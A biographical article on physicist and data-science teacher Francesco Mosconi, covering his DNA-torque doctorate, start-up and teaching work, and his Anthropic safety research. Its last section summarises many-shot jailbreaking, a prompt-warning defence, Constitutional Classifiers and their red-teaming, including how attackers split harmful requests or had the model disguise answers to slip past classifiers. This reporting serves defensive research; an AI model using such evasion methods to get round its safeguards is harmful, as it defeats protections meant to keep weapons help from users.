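# Francesco Mosconi: from biophysics and data science teaching to safety research at Anthropic

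## His career in outline and his training as a physicist

Francesco Mosconi is a physicist and data scientist who trained in Italy and France. His doctorate was in biophysics, on the mechanics of single molecules. He then moved into technology companies, co-founded the wearable-device start-up Spire, set up the training firm Catalit and wrote the textbook *Zero to Deep Learning*. In 2023 he joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to work on AI safety.

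Most of what he has taught since is machine learning, which means building programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A large language model, such as Claude, is a neural network trained to predict text. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

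Only two of the career dates in the table below rest on primary documents. The cover of Mosconi's doctoral thesis, *Fluctuations in biological molecules* (2008), gives the date he submitted it. In a podcast interview of 7 February 2024, Searching for the Question's *AI Safety with Francesco Mosconi* (2024), he refers to Anthropic as his employer. The year of Singularity University comes from a first-person biography, presumably his own text, published by the training company QA. The other dates come from profile sites that do not give their sources. One profile is Coursalytics' *Francesco Mosconi*, on a site that lists course teachers. Two more are in the staff directory The Org. The Org's *Francesco Mosconi* gives October 2023 as his start at Anthropic, and The Org's other *Francesco Mosconi* page dates his roles at an investment fund and at You.com.

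| Period | Role | Where the dates come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003 | Laurea (Italian university degree) at Padua, with an Erasmus year at Imperial College London in 2001–02 | Profile site: Coursalytics |
| 2004–2008 | Joint doctorate, Padua and Paris | Start, profile site: Coursalytics. End, primary document: Mosconi |
| 2011 | Singularity University summer programme | Course biography: QA |
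| 2011–2012 | Short posts at Socialbakers, VeNetWork and Roche | Profile site: Coursalytics |
| 2013–2015 | Chief Data Officer, Spire | Profile site: Coursalytics |
| 2014–2016 | Lead instructor, General Assembly | Profile site: Coursalytics |
| From 2015 | Founder and head of Catalit | Profile sites: Coursalytics, The Org |
| From 2020 | General partner, Pioneer Fund | Profile site: The Org |
| From 2021 | Advisor and head of analytics, You.com | Profile site: The Org |
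| From October 2023 | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | Month, profile site: The Org. There by February 2024, primary document: Searching for the Question |

### A doctorate between Padua and Paris

Mosconi began his doctorate at the University of Padua under Amos Maritan. In 2004 he attended a summer school at Les Houches in the French Alps, where Terence Strick, who taught a course there, told him that a young student could perfectly well approach David Bensimon in Paris. Bensimon became his second supervisor and took him into the LPS, a physics laboratory of the École Normale Supérieure. Two of its members, Vincent Croquette and Jean-François Allemand, later co-authored the DNA papers with him. Croquette had no formal role in his training, but Mosconi credits him in the acknowledgements with contributing to every accomplishment of the work. He also thanks Maria Manosa for lending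 him her instrument, and not only on nights and weekends, and writes that he could not have got his main results otherwise.

Biographies of Mosconi differ on where he did his doctorate. QA lists Padua and Paris VI, while Udemy, the course platform, lists Padua and the École Normale Supérieure. Both are partly right. He submitted the thesis to Paris VI, the French university also called the Université Pierre et Marie Curie, and did the experiments at the École Normale. The thesis cover misprints the university's name as "Paris IV", but the address further down gives Paris 6. The Org's phrase "dual PhDs" is the most likely to mislead, because although the doctorate involved two universities, there was one thesis and one jury. The date on the cover, 31 July 2008, is the day of submission; the space for the defence date is blank.

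The thesis describes three experiments, the first of which failed. In 2005 and 2006 Mosconi tried to observe a single enzyme at work while pulling on it. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and measuring a test tube full of them gives only their average rate. Earlier experiments on single enzymes had found that identical copies work at different speeds, and that one copy changes speed over time. Nobody knew whether changes in the protein's shape were the cause. Mosconi hoped to find out by deforming the molecule with a known force and tracking its activity through the flashes of its fluorescent product. He built three versions of the microscope. "This ambitious project did not go to a good end", he writes, most likely because the group lacked experience with fluorescence microscopy. He wrote the attempt up anyway so that later students would not repeat the mistakes,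 and some of the preparatory thinking went into "Some nonlinear challenges in biology", a 2008 article in the journal *Nonlinearity* that he wrote with six co-authors.

### Measuring the torque on one DNA molecule

The DNA experiments went better and led to his best-documented result in physics, reported in *Torque determination on DNA with magnetic tweezers* (2008), by Mosconi, Allemand, Bensimon and Croquette. *Physical Review Letters* received the paper on 3 September 2008, five weeks after Mosconi submitted his thesis, and published it in 2009.

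The two strands of DNA's double helix cannot swivel freely around each other while both are unbroken, so proteins that copy, read or pack DNA twist it as they work. This twist matters to the cell because underwound DNA opens more easily, exposing the genetic letters inside. Researchers would like to know the torque, or turning force, involved. In a molecule this small, it is a few piconewton-nanometres (pN nm), not much more than the energy of random thermal motion (k_BT), which is about 4.1 pN nm at room temperature.

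Magnetic tweezers hold one DNA molecule between a glass surface and a magnetic bead about a micrometre across. Each end is attached at several points so that the molecule cannot spin loose. The field of two small magnets above the bead weakens with distance, and this gradient pulls the bead upward and stretches the DNA. Moving the magnets closer increases the force. The field also fixes the bead's orientation, so rotating the magnets once puts one turn of twist into the molecule. A camera tracks the bead, and the size of the diffraction rings around its image gives its height and therefore the DNA's extension.

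The force can be calculated from the bead's jitter. Water molecules knock the bead sideways and the stretched DNA pulls it back, like the string of an upside-down pendulum, so a stronger pull leaves less jitter. The force is F = k_BT · l / ⟨δx²⟩, where l is the DNA's extension and ⟨δx²⟩ is the mean square of the bead's sideways displacement.

The bead's angular jitter cannot be used to measure torque in the same way, because the magnets hold the bead's direction far too firmly. Mosconi estimates that they resist a sizeable turn of the bead with around 10,000 pN nm, about a thousand times the torque at which the strands of DNA separate. The experimenter therefore sets the angle but cannot measure the torque directly. Other groups had found ways to do so. In 2007, Deufel and colleagues measured torque directly by turning a tiny transparent particle with polarised laser light, but their apparatus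 is sophisticated and hard to use at forces below 1 pN, which may well be the range that matters most in biology.

The paper uses thermodynamics to work out the torque from measurements with ordinary tweezers, a method Zhang and Marko had suggested earlier in 2008. The method relies on the fact that DNA twisted under tension behaves like a rubber tube. At first the tube's length hardly changes, while the torque rises in proportion to the number of turns. Past a certain point, bending takes less energy than further twisting, and the tube buckles into a loop. Each further turn lengthens the coiled part, called a plectoneme, and shortens the tube, while the torque stays roughly constant.

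Now let G be the free energy of the molecule, which depends on the force F and on the total angle of twist θ. The extension is l = −∂G/∂F at fixed θ, and the torque is Γ = ∂G/∂θ at fixed F. Differentiate the first with respect to θ and the second with respect to F, and the same mixed derivative appears in both, with opposite signs. So

∂Γ/∂F (at fixed θ) = −∂l/∂θ (at fixed F).

At a given twist, in other words, the torque grows with force exactly as fast as the molecule would shorten per unit of added angle. The right-hand side needs only a count of turns and a measurement of height. Summing it over a range of forces gives the difference in torque between any two of them:

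Γ(F, θ) = Γ(F₀, θ) − ∫ (∂l/∂θ) dF′, with the integral running from F₀ to F.

This leaves an unknown constant, Γ(F₀, θ), which Mosconi and colleagues fixed by requiring that an untwisted molecule have no torque. They started at their highest force, 3.9 pN, with the molecule just at the point of buckling, and integrated down in force at constant twist until the DNA was well into its coiled state. They then moved to a smaller twist at the same force, assuming that torque is constant along the coiled part of the curve, and integrated back up. This method works only above about 2% overtwisting, where they could locate the buckling point. Below that, they extended the straight part of a high-force curve down to zero. The choice of curve changed the result by less than 1 pN nm.

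The sideways step is the weak point. Mosconi notes in his thesis that some other models, and preliminary data from Strick, suggested that the torque is not quite constant there. In an early draft of the paper, included in the thesis, the torques differ from the laser measurements by 8 to 10 pN nm, and he suspected that the constant was the cause. In the published version, the two sets of curves lie close together. The authors suggest that the remaining differences in buckling torque might come from the DNA sequence or the salt in the solution.

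For the torsional stiffness of DNA they found C = 94 ± 7 nm. The unit is a length because they divide the stiffness by k_BT. Over a stretch of about this length, thermal motion alone twists the molecule by about a radian. The effective stiffness falls at low force because a slack molecule can absorb some of the twist by bending, which may explain why older measurements on DNA in bulk gave low values. Salt concentration hardly affected C, but it changed the buckling torque by up to a factor of two, with higher values at low salt.

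The DNA molecule in the experiment was 5.4 µm long, and its strands wound around each other about 1,500 times. Before buckling, each added turn raises the torque by 2π · C · k_BT / l, which is 2π × 94 × 4.1 / 5,400, or about 0.45 pN nm. At a force of 0.42 pN the buckling torque was about 6 pN nm, so the DNA should buckle after some 13 turns. DNA is softer to twist at this force, and the correction formula that Mosconi and his co-authors fitted to their data lowers C to about 74 nm. That raises the count to 17 turns, still only about 1% of the 1,500. The small circular DNA molecules of bacteria are often underwound by 6%, which would be 90 turns here, so most of that twist must sit in coils. Mosconi and his co-authors calculate that such a circle is under this same tension of 0.42 pN and torque of 6 pN nm, not far from the roughly 9 pN nm at which underwound strands separate. They think this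 closeness may be why gene activity responds so variably to DNA sequence and twist.

A simple theory that treats the first loop as a plain circle of DNA, which Mosconi uses in an earlier chapter of the thesis, fits the data less well. It predicts a buckling torque of √(2A·F·k_BT), where A, about 50 nm, measures resistance to bending. At 0.42 pN this gives 13 pN nm, twice the measured value. The theory also predicts that the torque grows as the square root of the force, but the measured torque grew as the force to the power 0.72 ± 0.07. Marko's more elaborate model reproduced the trends but could not fit all the measurements at once, probably because it assumes the coiled DNA is equally stiff at every force.

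The third experiment loosened the magnets' hold on the bead. In these "soft" magnetic tweezers, six electromagnets replaced the permanent magnets and rotated the field faster than the bead could turn in water, so the bead lagged behind. By reversing the rotation every few turns and making the field slightly elliptical, Mosconi could hold the bead at a chosen angle, as if by a weak, adjustable spring. This hold was loose enough to make the bead's angular jitter visible, so the torque could be measured. However, a single curve of torque against twist took three days of continuous recording on one molecule, mainly because the device needed large beads, which relax slowly.

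### Singularity University

Coursalytics lists nothing between the doctorate and 2011, when, according to QA's biography, Mosconi graduated from Singularity University's summer programme. According to Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil proposed the institution in 2008. From 2009 it ran courses at the NASA Research Park in Silicon Valley on applying fast-growing technologies to large social problems. An archived wiki entry, *Singularity University*, describes one summer course, the Graduate Studies Program, which took 80 students for ten weeks once a year at a fee of $25,000. Mosconi almost certainly attended this course. The biography does not mention what he worked on there.

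The profile site Coursalytics lists Mosconi as Singularity University's ambassador for Italy in 2012–13 and, in the same years, as co-founder and vice-president of Axelera, a non-profit association. In 2012 Axelera ran a contest for a place on the university's summer programme, with a $30,000 scholarship, for projects that would improve the lives of at least three million people in Italy within three years. Fondazione Bassetti's account of the contest names only David Orban as founder, so the evidence for Mosconi's role in Axelera comes from Coursalytics. Orban also hosts the podcast on which Mosconi talked in 2024 about his work at Anthropic.

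## Start-up work, Catalit and teaching deep learning

Mosconi taught at Digital Accademia from 2012 to 2014, according to Coursalytics. He was still teaching there when he joined Spire, a San Francisco start-up making a wearable sensor, in 2013. He later built his own training business.

### Spire

Spire's device clipped on at the hip or torso and tracked breathing and movement. In the company's launch announcement, published by Today's Medical Developments as *Wearable tracks physical movement and state of mind*, co-founder Neema Moraveji said that it measured more than ten characteristics of each breath to assess stress and focus. For example, the app would alert wearers to a tense half-hour at work and suggest a breathing exercise or a walk. A company profile on the recruitment site Hired lists the signals tracked as the length of each inhalation and exhalation, pauses in breathing, steps,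 gait and posture. Spire inferred from the breathing whether the wearer was tense, calm or focused. The company was handling over 4 billion data points a day when it wrote the profile.

The signal doesn't directly show any of those three states. According to MedTech Innovator's *Spire*, the company's sensor measures the chest expanding and contracting, so the raw data is a line that rises and falls. The data team would first have to separate breathing from other movements of the torso, such as walking or slumping in a chair, before using the peaks and troughs to time each breath. For example, breathing in for two seconds and out for three gives a rate of 12 breaths a minute, while a second and a half each way gives 20.

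Inferring that someone is "tense" from 20 breaths a minute is harder, because a person climbing stairs may breathe just as fast. Activity data helps to rule out exertion, but the team would still need recordings from people who had reported how they felt, and would have to allow for differences in how people breathe at rest. This account is a reconstruction from the inputs and outputs that Spire described. In its texts, Spire does not credit any part of the analysis to Mosconi, but he was clearly interested in the problem, as Coursalytics lists a 2013 TEDx talk of his under the title "Quantify your happiness".

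It is uncertain whether he co-founded the company. His Udemy biography and most of his other course biographies call him co-founder and chief data officer, but the launch announcement names only Moraveji and Jonathan Palley as founders. *People at Spire Health*, on the start-up directory Wellfound, adds Ben Yule but not Mosconi. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which took Spire into its Winter 2015 batch, lists only founders still active in the company on its page *Spire Health*. Moraveji is the only one listed, so Mosconi's absence there doesn't indicate whether he was a founder.

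The other two lists count for more, but they disagree about Yule, so at least one either is incomplete or uses a stricter definition of a founder. Some evidence also supports Mosconi. Y Combinator gives 2013 as the founding year, the same year Coursalytics gives for his start, and the launch announcement mentions unnamed Singularity University alumni in the core team. The Org credits him with studies at Y Combinator, which is not a school, so this probably refers to Spire's time in the programme. On the other hand, his instructor page at General Assembly calls him only the former chief data officer. He probably joined very early as the senior data person, and he and the company may define "founder" differently. An early team page or a company filing could settle the question.

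Coursalytics has him leaving in 2015. Spire later turned to monitoring patients with lung disease, and another company has since acquired it.

### Catalit and Data Weekends

Coursalytics and The Org both date Catalit, Mosconi's training and consulting firm, to 2015. According to its partner page at Cloud Academy, an online training company, Catalit sold technical courses for engineers, workshops for executives, and consulting on machine learning systems, which could include building the models. The executive workshops also covered "exponential technologies", a favourite theme of Singularity University.

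Mosconi's biographies describe the clients as start-ups and Fortune 500 companies, without naming any. The nearest thing to a client list is a Meetup advertisement for a 2018 course, which names Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and several others as users of the software taught. It adds that the organisers had been in those buildings and worked with those teams, which could mean anything from a training contract to a guest lecture.

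The Cloud Academy page quotes Carlo Bellini as Catalit's "Founder", but Mosconi's biographies give Mosconi that title. The most likely explanation is that Catalit had two founders. According to Udemy's *Learn the essentials of Data Science in just one weekend*, Catalit was the parent company of Data Weekends, a series of workshops for programmers, with Mosconi as founder and lead instructor.

The fullest account of a workshop comes from Brad Allen, who took a two-day class while Mosconi was also teaching at General Assembly, so probably in 2015 or 2016. Eight people were in the room, including data scientists, backend engineers and start-up founders. Mosconi began with practical problems and showed which kind of method suited each. The participants then worked in pairs through Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix explanation with runnable code. He had written the code but not run it, so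 they could guess what a model would do before running it themselves.

Allen reproduces part of one notebook, which uses the K-means algorithm to sort iris flowers into three groups based on four measurements of each flower. K-means starts from guessed group centres, assigns each flower to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its flowers, and repeats until nothing changes. The participant then has to set the starting guesses to "random" and say what happens.

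A smaller example with made-up flowers illustrates the question. Four flowers have petals 1 or 5 cm long and sepals 3 or 4 cm wide, with one flower for each combination, and must be divided into two groups. The sensible split is by petal length. Each flower is then 0.5 cm from its group's centre, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1.

Now suppose the algorithm happens to start from the two short-petalled flowers. Each long-petalled flower joins the one with the same sepal width, and both centres move to the halfway point, a petal length of 3 cm. The algorithm then stops, because every flower is already nearest to its own centre. The squared distances now add up to 4 × 2² = 16, sixteen times the earlier total.

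Two of the six possible starting pairs lead to this trap, so a random start fails one time in three. The usual alternative, k-means++, picks the second centre with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the first. Here the squared distances are 1, 16 and 17, so the risk falls to 1 in 34. A participant who only changed the setting might well have seen no difference, because the class was using scikit-learn, which by default runs ten random starts and keeps the best result. Allen recalls that Mosconi also had the class set the starting points themselves, which does expose the problem.

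Allen recommended the workshop wholeheartedly, but with some reservations. Participants' skills varied so much that the pace was sometimes too slow or too fast for him, and at other times for others. Two full days left people tired even during the lectures. He also found his Python too weak to get the most out of the workshop, even after working through three tutorials beforehand, and thought it best suited an "advanced beginner" in both programming and statistics. A hobbyist who reviewed a longer Data Weekends course on CourseHorse also struggled with some of the code, and praised Mosconi for walking them through it.

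SF Station's *Intro to Machine Learning with Python & Scikit-Learn 2-days workshop* advertises an April 2018 class with much the same format and contents, half theory and half practice. A companion workshop, advertised in Gary's Guide's *Intro to Deep Learning with Python*, moved on to neural networks and was part of a three-weekend series called "Zero to Deep Learning".

### Other teaching posts

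Coursalytics lists Mosconi as a lead instructor at General Assembly from 2014 to 2016. He was also a lead instructor at The Data Incubator, another data science school, but his biographies don't include the dates. They also mention training sessions at conferences, and Coursalytics lists an introduction to data science at ODSC West in 2015. His instructor page at Cloud Academy is undated, though the site filed his photograph under March 2019. QA has a nearly identical biography.

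His Udemy course, *Deep Learning with Python and Keras*, has ten hours of video. Comidoc, a course tracker, lists its creation date as 10/03/2017, which could mean March or October, and its last update as August 2019. His co-instructor was Jose Portilla, whom Careers360 identifies as head of data science at the training firm Pierian Data. In June 2026, Udemy's page for the Data Weekends account showed 28,363 learners and 3,897 reviews across everything the account offers.

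### Zero to Deep Learning

"Zero to Deep Learning" was Mosconi's main teaching project. He used the name for the weekend series, a five-day bootcamp, a book and a collection of public code. The "zero" means no prior knowledge of deep learning, but the bootcamp did require a year of Python. Its advertisement on Meetup, *Zero to Deep Learning Bootcamp*, is aimed at software engineers, their managers and data analysts.

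The publisher \newline, formerly Fullstack.io, sells the book for $129 as a digital package with code and notebooks. Its sales page, \newline's *Zero to Deep Learning*, lists more than 760 pages but no year, edition or author; Mosconi's biographies identify him as the author. The advertisement for a bootcamp in February 2018 does not mention a book, while a later one includes a copy in the price of a course using TensorFlow 2.0, the version of Google's deep learning software released in 2019. The book therefore probably appeared in 2018 or 2019.

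The book starts with data handling and ordinary machine learning, then introduces neural networks and how they work internally. It next covers convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image so that an edge detector works wherever the edge is. It then moves on to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and retain information from earlier steps, and then to text. The later, more practical chapters cover training on graphics processors, improving a model's performance, reusing models that others have trained, and putting a finished model online. The book ends with exercises and solutions. No chapter title mentions the transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that today's large language models are built on.

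Most of the deep learning code uses Keras, a Python library that lets a programmer describe a network layer by layer and uses TensorFlow for the underlying calculations. SF Station, in an advertisement for one of the workshops, recommends Keras for fast experimentation and as an easy way to start using TensorFlow. Keras suits a five-day course because students can train a working network early and study how it works afterwards.

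The bootcamp projects included predicting house prices, recognising objects in images, forecasting energy use and building an online service that works out a phone's location from wifi signals. Another was a language detector, which Allen had already built in his weekend class. The model learned from Wikipedia pages in several languages and had to identify the language of new text. The participants cut the text into overlapping runs of three characters, called trigrams, so "chest" became "che", "hes" and "est". Counting trigrams turns text into numbers, and languages differ a good deal in which trigrams they use.

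Invented counts are enough to show how this works. Suppose that samples of 10,000 trigrams in English and in Italian contain the following:

| Trigram | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| che | 4 | 40 |
| hes | 4 | 0 |
| est | 12 | 15 |
| the | 150 | 0 |

A simple method scores each language by multiplying its counts for the trigrams in the new text. For "chest" that gives English 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 and Italian 40 × 0 × 15 = 0. English wins only because one trigram happened to be missing from the Italian sample, which reduced Italian's score to zero. A single foreign name in an Italian text could rule out Italian in the same way. The standard fix is to add one to every count. English then scores 5 × 5 × 13 = 325 and Italian 41 × 1 × 16 = 656, so the method now wrongly picks Italian for "chest", by about two to one.

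More text fixes this, because a sentence seldom misleads such a model, though a single word easily can. "The chest" adds four trigrams. One of them, "the", multiplies the English score by 151 and leaves the Italian score unchanged. Ignoring the other three, English now leads by about 75 to one.

Allen tried several models, and the most accurate was one that learns a weight for each trigram by making small corrections after its mistakes, instead of multiplying counts. Participants tested their models on text they had held back, because a model can look excellent on examples it has already seen. At the end they put the detector on the web as a small application. The exercise needs no deep learning, but it takes a beginner through every step from collecting data to building a program that other people can use. The later projects follow the same steps with neural networks.

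The one-week bootcamp cost far more than the three-weekend course. CourseHorse lists the three-weekend *Zero to Deep Learning* bundle at $1,158.70 for 48 hours, about $24 an hour, and listed the one-week version at $2,803.61 for 40 hours, or $70 an hour. The first one-week course ran from 25 February to 3 March 2018 with Startup Basecamp, which also offered lodging. The organisers warned in the advertisement that they "may be too tired to ever do one again", but they later ran another, adding time on a cloud graphics processor and daily advice on students' own projects.

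Much of the code is free. The GitHub account Zero to Deep Learning holds nine repositories, including the bootcamp, a walkthrough of a first model and a small project charting Covid-19 data. A student's copy of the bootcamp repository, Zero to Deep Learning (2017), preserves a licence that lets anyone reuse and sell the material, with Mosconi, Dataweekends and Catalit as joint copyright holders. The code for the Udemy course is in a separate repository, Dataweekends' *Zero to Deep Learning® Video Course*, with instructions for running the notebooks free on Google's machines, so students don't need to buy a graphics processor. The tested systems include macOS 10.15.7, which Apple released in September 2020, so someone was still maintaining the code a year after the course's last recorded update.

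Published criticism of the book is scarce. \newline's page shows an undated average of 4.4 out of 5 from only 15 ratings, 12 of them full marks. The Udemy course drew more comment. *Deep Learning with Python and Keras*, a page on the Udemy affiliate OpenCourser, collects remarks from learners. Many praise the clear explanations and the balance of theory and practice. Others complain of unnaturally cut audio, missing lectures and no solution to the last exercises. One found the course a little too fast for a complete beginner, another wanted to reach Keras sooner, and a third asked for more mathematics. A reviewer writing in Portuguese thought it too narrow, with little beyond Keras, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. The complaints about pace closely resemble Allen's, and they are hard to avoid in a ten-hour course that promises to teach so much to people with very different backgrounds.

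### You.com, Pioneer Fund and the FAO

The Org's profile of Mosconi lists three more roles from these years, but they need a better source. According to the profile, he has been a general partner at Pioneer Fund, specialising in AI investments, since 2020, and an adviser and head of analytics at the search company You.com since 2021. The profile also lists undated work as an AI expert for the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

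All three are plausible for someone who consulted on machine learning and had come through a Y Combinator start-up. But the same profile on The Org lists him as having "dual PhDs", and it is vague about his roles. It combines the titles of adviser and head of analytics in one phrase, though an adviser may spend a few hours a month with a company and a head of analytics normally runs a team. It also lists the You.com and Pioneer Fund roles as current alongside his job at Anthropic, so he may have kept them or the page may be out of date. The fund's list of partners, a statement from You.com and an FAO publication naming him could help confirm these roles.

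## His work at Anthropic

Mosconi has been a member of technical staff at Anthropic since October 2023. AI companies give this title to both researchers and engineers, so it indicates little about his duties. The Org says he works on AI safety but doesn't list his team. His name appears on three pieces of Anthropic research, dated April 2024, January 2025 and August 2025.

It is unclear whether he still worked there in late 2026. The Org listed him at Anthropic in late 2025. In June 2026 his Udemy biography still described him as head of Catalit, and the investor site Zonebourse gave his current post as general partner at Pioneer Fund. Anthropic does not appear on either page, even as a former employer, so both are probably out of date or incomplete and are weak evidence that he had left. The Org also credits him with demonstrating AI capabilities to G7 governments, without giving a date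 or occasion. The same sentence describes Catalit, so this may have been consulting work.

Two of the three publications include an author-contribution statement, which lists who did what. These statements are the best evidence of what he did at Anthropic.

### The Cautionary Warning Defense

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) described a jailbreak that exploits the very long prompts language models had recently become able to read. Anthropic announced the finding under the same title on 2 April 2024 and said it had briefed other developers in advance and put mitigations in place on its own systems (Anthropic, 2024).

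According to the paper, Mosconi "developed and evaluated the Cautionary Warning Defense". A search for his full name may miss the version that Anil and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, because his first name is misspelled as "Fracesco" in the author list.

Other members of the group had tried to remove the weakness by training the model further, which made the attack harder but gave no lasting protection. Mosconi's defence changes the prompt instead of the model. Before the model receives the prompt, the system adds a plain-language warning against being jailbroken at the beginning and another at the end. The second warning probably matters because it comes after everything the attacker has written, just before the model starts its answer.

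The researchers tested the defence on requests for help with deception, one category in a set of malicious requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time without any defence and 2% of the time with the warnings. An existing method, the In-Context Defense, which puts examples of refused requests in front of the prompt, lowered the rate only to 54%. The pattern was similar for shorter versions of the attack.

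A fall from 61% to 2% is large for a method that needs no retraining, but 2% still matters when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, about 35 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may always fail while others often get through. An average over a whole category doesn't show this difference.

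The bigger gap is that Anil and colleagues did not measure the effect on ordinary users. The warnings would surround harmless prompts too, and repeated mentions of jailbreaks might make a model refuse innocent questions. They presented the experiment as a first check on whether any defence of this kind could stop the attack, and left the effect on usefulness to future work. The result also dates from 2024 and concerns Claude 2.0, which Anthropic has since replaced.

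### Constitutional Classifiers

His second credit is on a much larger project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to stop universal jailbreaks. These are single strategies that work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject area. The project focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person trying to build one would need detailed answers to many questions in a row and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would therefore be of limited use to them, but a universal one would in effect give them a model without safeguards.

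The contribution statement lists Mosconi, Anjali Gopal and Logan Graham together for "domain expertise around harm areas", with no breakdown of what each of them did. His biophysics doctorate may be why he was useful here, though nothing in the paper makes that connection. The paper carries the name of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, but it has about forty authors, some from outside the company, so his authorship doesn't establish which team he belonged to.

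It is easier to see why the project needed such people. The system relies on classifiers, models that sort text into categories, here harmful and harmless. They learn the difference from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is permitted and what is restricted. In the example for chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Deciding where the first kind of question turns into the second takes more than skill in machine learning. Someone has to know which facts are in any textbook and which would help a novice past an obstacle.

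A language model writes the training examples from the constitution, so one overly broad rule can produce many harmless questions with the wrong label. Subject knowledge is also useful in testing. Sharma and colleagues found that it was far easier to get answers to some forbidden questions than to others, and they recommend testing on questions that a malicious person would need answered.

To make the training data, the researchers used a "helpful-only" model, one that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. It wrote questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They added ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers would not flag too much harmless content.

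Two classifiers then guard the main model. The input classifier checks the prompt and can block it, for instance when a user tries to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, or word fragment, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check on the finished text.

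One difficulty in training the output classifier is that the system cannot resume an answer after stopping it. Suppose the classifier gives three successive tokens of a harmless answer the scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7. The system stops the answer at the second token, so the low third score makes no difference. In training, the usual penalty for a score s on harmless text is −ln(1 − s), which is only 0.36 at the third token. If the researchers instead use the highest score so far, the third token counts as 0.8 and the penalty is 1.61. Every later token in the text then also adds a penalty of at least 1.61 for the false alarm.

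The highest score fits the real situation better, but it makes training unstable, since at each position the classifier learns only from the one token that scored highest. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the score at token t, and ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The classifier starts with the stable version and ends with the realistic one.

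### Testing the classifiers

Anthropic red-teamed a prototype by having people try to break it. It invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them participated actively. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range. The estimate was calibrated on self-reported hours, so it may still be too high.

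An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions. One appeared to, until the researchers found a deployment fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had triggered. When they required the full detail of an unguarded model, no participant succeeded on more than six questions across all their reports.

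The prototype achieved this but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which the authors call impractical. Participants also did best by exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that collected points through volume. This suggests that the scores overstate the true leakage. However, payments began once answers reached half the full detail, so participants had less reason to look for anything stronger.

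Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted content, and ran automated tests on it. This time the rules covered only chemical weapons. Jailbreak attempts unlike those used in training succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and under 5% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

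The prototype survived 3,000 hours of attack by people, while the improved version, which hardly ever refuses, was tested only against stored attacks. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of real traffic, several times the 0.38-point rise. Harmless chemistry questions were also refused more often than the average conversation. Further testing turned up weaknesses, as the researchers had expected.

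### Later attacks and a new design

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the two-classifier design much more heavily in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using 695,000 queries from red teamers. The red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, the standard nobody had reached in 2025. The people who found these four reported an average of 27 hours' work.

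This is consistent with the earlier result, since the prototype had refused nearly half of Claude.ai's traffic, while the researchers had set this version to refuse only about 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. But it suggests that much of the prototype's strength came from its strictness.

The successful attacks took advantage of each classifier seeing only half of the conversation. Some spread a request out so that the prompt looked innocent, and others had the model disguise its answer so that the reply made little sense without the prompt. Disguising its answers also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the two attacks differed so much in how far they reduced accuracy that an attacker could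 probably find one that reduced it less.

Their first change was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities, but it took 50% more compute to run. They made up for the extra compute by checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because an alarm there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

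In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

| Design tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
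|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The new design is clearly cheaper to run. If the earlier design still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%. The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The researchers compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

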